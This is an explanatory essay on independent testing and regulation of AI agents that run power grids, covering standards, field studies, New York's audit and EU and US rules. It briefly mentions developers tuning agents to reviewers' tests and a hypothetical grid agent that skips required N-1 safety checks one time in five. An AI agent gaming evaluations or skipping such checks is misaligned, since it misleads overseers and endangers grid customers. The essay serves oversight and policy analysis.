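IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying and validating systems, software and hardware, distinguishes three kinds of independence. Technical independence means that the reviewers did not help build the system, and that they work out for themselves what it should do. They use their own tools or check any they share with the developer. To validate the agent that relieves line A, they would write their own N-1 calculation instead of running the developer's.

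Managerial independence means that the reviewers belong to a separate organisation, decide what to test and how, and report without needing the developer's approval. For example, they could test a January week that the developer had left out and send the results straight to the grid operator. Financial independence means that the developer does not control the budget, so it cannot end the review by cutting off funding when the results look bad.

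A reviewer can have one kind of independence without the others. A university laboratory hired by a vendor may have excellent tools but depend on that vendor for its next contract. A regulator has its own budget and authority but may have nobody on staff who can run a power-flow study. IEEE 1012 describes several arrangements, from "classical" review, which is technically, managerially and financially independent, to "embedded" reviewers who work alongside the development team. Classical review is usually expected for systems whose failure could kill people.

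### Checking the developer's data or running a new test

In some outside reviews, the reviewers only recalculate the result from the developer's data. This can expose arithmetic errors, unjustified exclusions and confidence intervals that are too narrow. Reviewers need to collect new data to find a site that the developer never mentioned or a sensor that read two degrees low throughout the trial.

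*Faster, Cheaper, Better* (Callahan, Anthony and colleagues, 2014) compared collecting new data with reusing existing records for the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal electricity supplier in the north-western United States. Bonneville's field studies with separate meters often cost more than $15,000 per site and sometimes as much as $100,000. The team instead obtained monthly data for 36 sites from a maker of networked lighting controls. Metering that many sites would have cost over $500,000 and taken more than a year, while the reanalysis took a few weeks of staff time.

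The records did not describe the controls that the new system had replaced, so for most sites the team estimated the old running hours from a national survey. Eight buildings then appeared to use more energy with the new controls. The survey may have understated how long the lights in those buildings used to be on, but the team had no data to check this. A new test would have included measurements of the old system before it was replaced.

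Callahan and colleagues also discuss the risk that a vendor will "cherry-pick" its best projects. They suggest asking for data from newly installed sites, where nobody yet knows how well the system will perform. They add that reviews of published case studies have a similar bias, because few teams publish their failures.

A Pacific Northwest National Laboratory study of a controller on 66 rooftop heating and cooling units falls between a reanalysis and a new test. The vendor's equipment collected the data, but each unit switched daily between the old and new modes for a year, and the researchers did the analysis. Savings ranged from 22% to 91% and averaged 56%. The daily switching left the vendor much less room to choose a flattering baseline, though the researchers still relied on its equipment to record the data correctly. The savings were large partly because the incumbent was weak, running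 the fans at a constant speed.

### Hidden cases in the Grid Optimization Competition

An outside evaluator can also keep the test cases secret. ARPA-E, the US energy department's agency for high-risk research, did this in its Grid Optimization Competition, which ran three challenges between 2018 and 2023. Entrants wrote programs to solve AC optimal power flow while ensuring that the grid could survive a list of failures.

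In the first challenge, entrants uploaded their programs, and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory ran them on its own computers. The final round used networks that entrants had not seen, with up to about 30,000 nodes. Programs had 10 minutes in some divisions and 45 in others. Separate evaluation software then recalculated the cost of each solution and added penalties for overloaded lines and unbalanced power. A team led by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory won. Later challenges added line switching and schedules covering many time periods.

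This arrangement prevented entrants from tuning a program to the final cases, using a faster computer than their rivals or leaving out the networks on which their program failed. PowerAgentBench-SS uses a hidden evaluator for the same reason. However, entrants learn something about the hidden cases from every score the organisers return, so a serious evaluator needs new cases for each round.

The competition tested optimisation programs on a mathematical model of a grid, and every entrant solved the same published equations. The results are therefore good evidence of which programs solve that problem quickly and well. Like any test on a model, the competition could not reveal dangers missing from the equations, and it did not run the programs in closed loop.

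### Laboratory testing in Idaho

A laboratory can let an agent control real equipment without risking anyone's electricity supply. Idaho National Laboratory's *TAIGR* announces a programme, Testing for AI Grid Resilience, to do this with AI that manages power grids. The laboratory has a full-scale test grid that runs at up to 138 kilovolts, a voltage utilities use for transmission. Its researchers want to look for believable but wrong recommendations, attacks that manipulate an AI system's data or design, and weaknesses in how developers build these systems.

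TAIGR is voluntary and modelled on CyTRICS, an energy department programme that tests industrial control systems for security flaws. Its organisers promise a transparent method vetted by outside experts. A related project, AMARANTH, funded by the same department, is meant to address the industry's main concerns about AI safety. At TAIGR's first workshop, many vendors and equipment makers acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of their AI products.

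The announcement is good evidence that the industry wants outside testing, but it includes no test results, so it does not yet show how many faults such testing would find. A voluntary programme may also miss the products that most need testing, because a vendor that suspects a serious flaw in its agent has the most reason to stay away. If buyers insisted on a TAIGR report, that vendor would have to take part or lose sales.

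### A cloud controller in a San Diego office

Buyers get the most useful figure from field measurement by an outsider, as Gilliland shows in a study from the 2016 proceedings of the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy. Several vendors claimed that their cloud-based software cut the energy used for heating, cooling and ventilation by 10% to 40%. The software predicts a building's needs over the next 24 hours and adjusts its settings, for instance by cooling rooms in the morning before a hot afternoon. Gilliland's firm, kW Engineering, tested one vendor's product in a six-storey office in San Diego through a programme run by the utility San Diego Gas & Electric.

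The firm took readings every 15 minutes from a utility-grade meter that served only the heating and cooling equipment, for 18 months before the installation and 10 months after it. It fitted separate models of electricity use to the readings from before and after, with the time of week, outdoor temperature and occupancy as inputs, then ran both models on the same typical year of weather. When the engineers learned that one floor had emptied at the end of 2013, they discarded that year's data so that the building had the same tenants in both periods. A vendor might have kept the busier months in the baseline, which would have made the saving look larger.

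The estimated saving was 10.7%, near the bottom of the range that vendors claimed. Gilliland gives an uncertainty of 4.4% at 68% confidence. If that means percentage points of energy use, as the comparison with the industry's standard suggests, the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 19%. The software very probably saved energy, but the saving could have been well below 10%. Heating, cooling and ventilation take about 40% of the electricity in large Californian offices, so the saving would be around 4% of a typical office's total electricity use.

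The study also tested how the software responded to simulated requests from the utility to reduce demand. It cut demand by 8% over two hours in one test and by 4% over four hours in the other. Tenants did not complain more often, and staff never turned the software off for operational reasons, although it sometimes lost its internet connection. The software would take 6.5 years to pay for itself without a subsidy, longer than the usual five-year contract, and 4.8 years with the utility's expected subsidy.

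Although the study was independent, it compared the building before and after a single change, which is less reliable than switching at random between the two controllers. Average indoor temperatures changed by up to 1.3°F, but the sensors were too imprecise to show whether that change was real. If the rooms were slightly warmer, part of the saving came from less cooling rather than better control. Gilliland also warns against applying the result to other buildings or other vendors' software.

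### New York's inventory of utilities' AI

Public regulators can ask for information that a private reviewer could not obtain. Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (2026) reports that the state has begun to examine how its gas, water and electric utilities use AI. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the Public Service Commission issued an order on 17 September 2026 giving each utility 60 days to list every use of AI in its operations and disclose its policies and procedures for those uses. The commission will judge whether those procedures are adequate by comparing them with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. Utilities will then have to report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

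The order covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. That includes both the line A agent and a simple demand forecast. The commission thinks problems such as hallucinations, cyberattacks, configuration errors and "functional brittleness" could harm the safety and reliability of critical infrastructure.

This kind of audit can find an agent that nobody outside the utility knew about, or a utility with no plan for turning its agent off. It doesn't measure how well any agent performs. A utility's written procedure could require an N-1 check before every switching action while its agent skips the check one time in five. The commission would find that out only if it also examined the agent's logs or ordered a test.

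### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* explains that these systems are high-risk because a failure could endanger people's lives and health on a large scale.

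Even so, the Act does not require outside assessment of these systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) assesses its own product without a notified body, an organisation that national authorities have authorised to assess products. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider checks its quality management, compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements, and checks its design and development process.

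The European Commission has the power to extend the requirement for outside assessment to infrastructure, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. An agent built into a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, may also need an outside assessment under the law governing that product.

The rules were due to apply to infrastructure from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed that date to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. Systems already in use on the starting date stay exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A vendor that puts its agent on the market in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design without even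 the self-assessment.

It is also uncertain which agents count as safety components. The July regulation excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimising performance, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A failure of the line A agent could black out a city, so it would probably be covered. In May, the Commission published draft guidelines, as Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, explains that they would cover a system only if its user is an organisation that the authorities have designated as a "critical entity". The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples for electricity:

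| AI system | Draft classification |
| --- | --- |
| Finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown | High-risk |
| Finds anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check | Not high-risk |
| Warns the control centre of a likely outage, as one precaution among several | Not high-risk |
| Forecasts demand, while separate systems handle safety | Not high-risk |
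| Forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision, even though an error could affect stability | Not high-risk |

The top two rows describe such similar tools that a provider could reasonably be unsure which one it had built. None of the examples is an agent that itself switches lines or redispatches power.

Even a willing provider would struggle to know what counts as a pass. Tjhay and colleagues note that the AI Act requires robustness without giving a method for measuring it. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 defines relevant properties such as stability, but mainly for systems that classify data or predict numbers, and it sets no performance measures. The European Union cited late technical standards as one reason for its delay.

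### What US bodies require and advise

NERC's reliability standards, which are mandatory in the United States once FERC approves them, mostly govern results, procedures and staffing rather than the operator's choice of software. For example, transmission operators must assess the state of their grid at least every 30 minutes, whatever tools they use. For the most critical control systems, cybersecurity standards require operators to test certain changes before deploying them, but only to confirm that security controls still work, not that the software makes good decisions.

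As of 2025, no NERC standard required an outside body to test an AI agent before it could act on the grid. NERC's regional organisations audit transmission operators, normally every three years, but they check compliance with the existing standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework recommends regular assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who were not front-line developers, so a company can follow it without using an outside assessor.

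NERC requires transmission operators to staff their control rooms with dispatchers who have passed its certification exam. But an agent that took over some of a dispatcher's decisions would need no equivalent certificate, although a human supervisor might still need one.

### What outside reviewers can miss

Independent review helps less when the reviewers use the developer's records and simulator. Suppose an agent has 100 faults, 20 of which cannot appear in the developer's simulator because it omits some of the plant's behaviour. The developer finds 90% of the other 80, leaving 28 faults. An equally skilled reviewer using the same simulator finds about seven more, leaving about 21. If the reviewer's own simulator can also reproduce half of the 20 hidden faults, about 12 remain. The Texas grid operator's models did not predict the solar disconnections in the 2021 Odessa disturbance, so a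 reviewer who had used those models beforehand would have missed them too.

Separate teams also tend to make similar mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They ran 27 versions of a program, each written separately to the same specification, on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than chance would explain, probably because some inputs are hard for everybody. A calculation that treats two opinions as independent therefore overstates the value of the second.

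Payment can bias reviewers as well. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with environmental audits in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of payment, but it suggests that a vendor should not choose who certifies its agent.

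Access to data is another common obstacle. Callahan and colleagues found that one smart-thermostat company feared outsiders could reconstruct its control method from raw data. Companies addressed many such concerns by anonymizing the data and combining readings over intervals of more than ten minutes. Combining readings this way works for a study of furnace running times, but for a grid agent that acts every five minutes, it could hide a dangerous switching action and its reversal in the same average.

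Utilities keep detailed grid models confidential because an attacker could use them to choose which lines to damage. Reviewers can work on the utility's premises, or they can send the utility a test program and receive only the scores. If the utility runs the program itself, someone has to confirm that it ran the right version on the right cases.

Qualified reviewers are scarce because the work requires knowledge of power systems, machine learning and statistics, and many people who have it already work for utilities or vendors. The small field also makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid, since a reviewer may soon take a job with a company they reviewed.

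If a review takes six months and the developer updates the agent every month, the approved version will be six updates old by the time the review ends. EU rules require a new assessment after a substantial modification, but they exempt changes to a learning system that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. An agent that retrains every day, like the one Luo and colleagues tested, could perhaps remain covered by its original assessment for years. The reviewer could keep a secret set of test cases and run every update on them. This would take hours instead of months, and the reviewer would repeat the full study only after a large change or a bad score.

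### Whether to make outside review compulsory

The main argument for compulsory review is that the agent's owner does not bear all of the risk. In the earlier example, an agent saved €730,000 a year but added €1 million a year in expected losses from blackouts. The owner keeps the savings, while much of the loss falls on customers and neighbouring grids. An owner who considers only its own accounts could sensibly approve an agent that makes everyone else worse off. The outside investigation near Odessa also provides some support, because most solar plant owners learned something new about their own equipment from it.

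A review's value depends on how likely it is to find a serious fault. Suppose a review costs €300,000 and delays the agent by six months, losing €365,000 in savings. The total cost is then €665,000. Suppose also that the agent would run for five years, and that the review might find a fault that adds €1 million a year in expected blackout losses and that engineers can fix cheaply. Finding the fault would be worth €5 million, so the review pays for itself if the chance of finding one exceeds about 13%. Reviewers could not measure such a small blackout risk directly, but they could find its cause, such as an agent that ignores N-1 security.

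A full independent review is usually not worth the cost for a single building. An agent that saves $20,000 a year per building would not justify a $100,000 field study at every site, and the owner would bear most of the loss from a bad result. A vendor with 200 such customers could fund one study for $500 per customer, provided someone other than the vendor chose the building. Utilities that subsidise the software also have a reason to pay for independent measurement, as San Diego's utility did.

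Opponents of compulsory review have good arguments too. The fixed costs of review weigh most on small developers, so a requirement could leave the market to a few large ones. A certificate might also make control-room staff less watchful, and developers might tune their agents to whatever reviewers usually test. If a new agent would have been better than the incumbent system, delaying it for review leaves the infrastructure less safe in the meantime. And if there are too few competent reviewers, a legal requirement could produce long queues or shallow reviews.

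These objections support a narrow requirement rather than none. A regulator could require outside review only when an agent is first allowed to act on a transmission grid without a dispatcher's approval, and leave advisory tools to internal testing and public audits like New York's. Much of the review could take place during shadow operation, when the utility is waiting anyway. The regulator could assign the reviewer and collect the fee. The approval could specify the version tested, the territory covered and the conditions under which the approval lapses.

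Regulators could try this in the EU's "regulatory sandboxes", where developers can test new AI systems under an authority's supervision, including in real conditions. Each member state must have at least one running by 2 August 2027. The EU has also added an "agentic AI" category to the list of technologies in which notified bodies can be designated as competent. A grid agent could be among the first systems these bodies assess, if its developer volunteers or the Commission extends the requirement to infrastructure.
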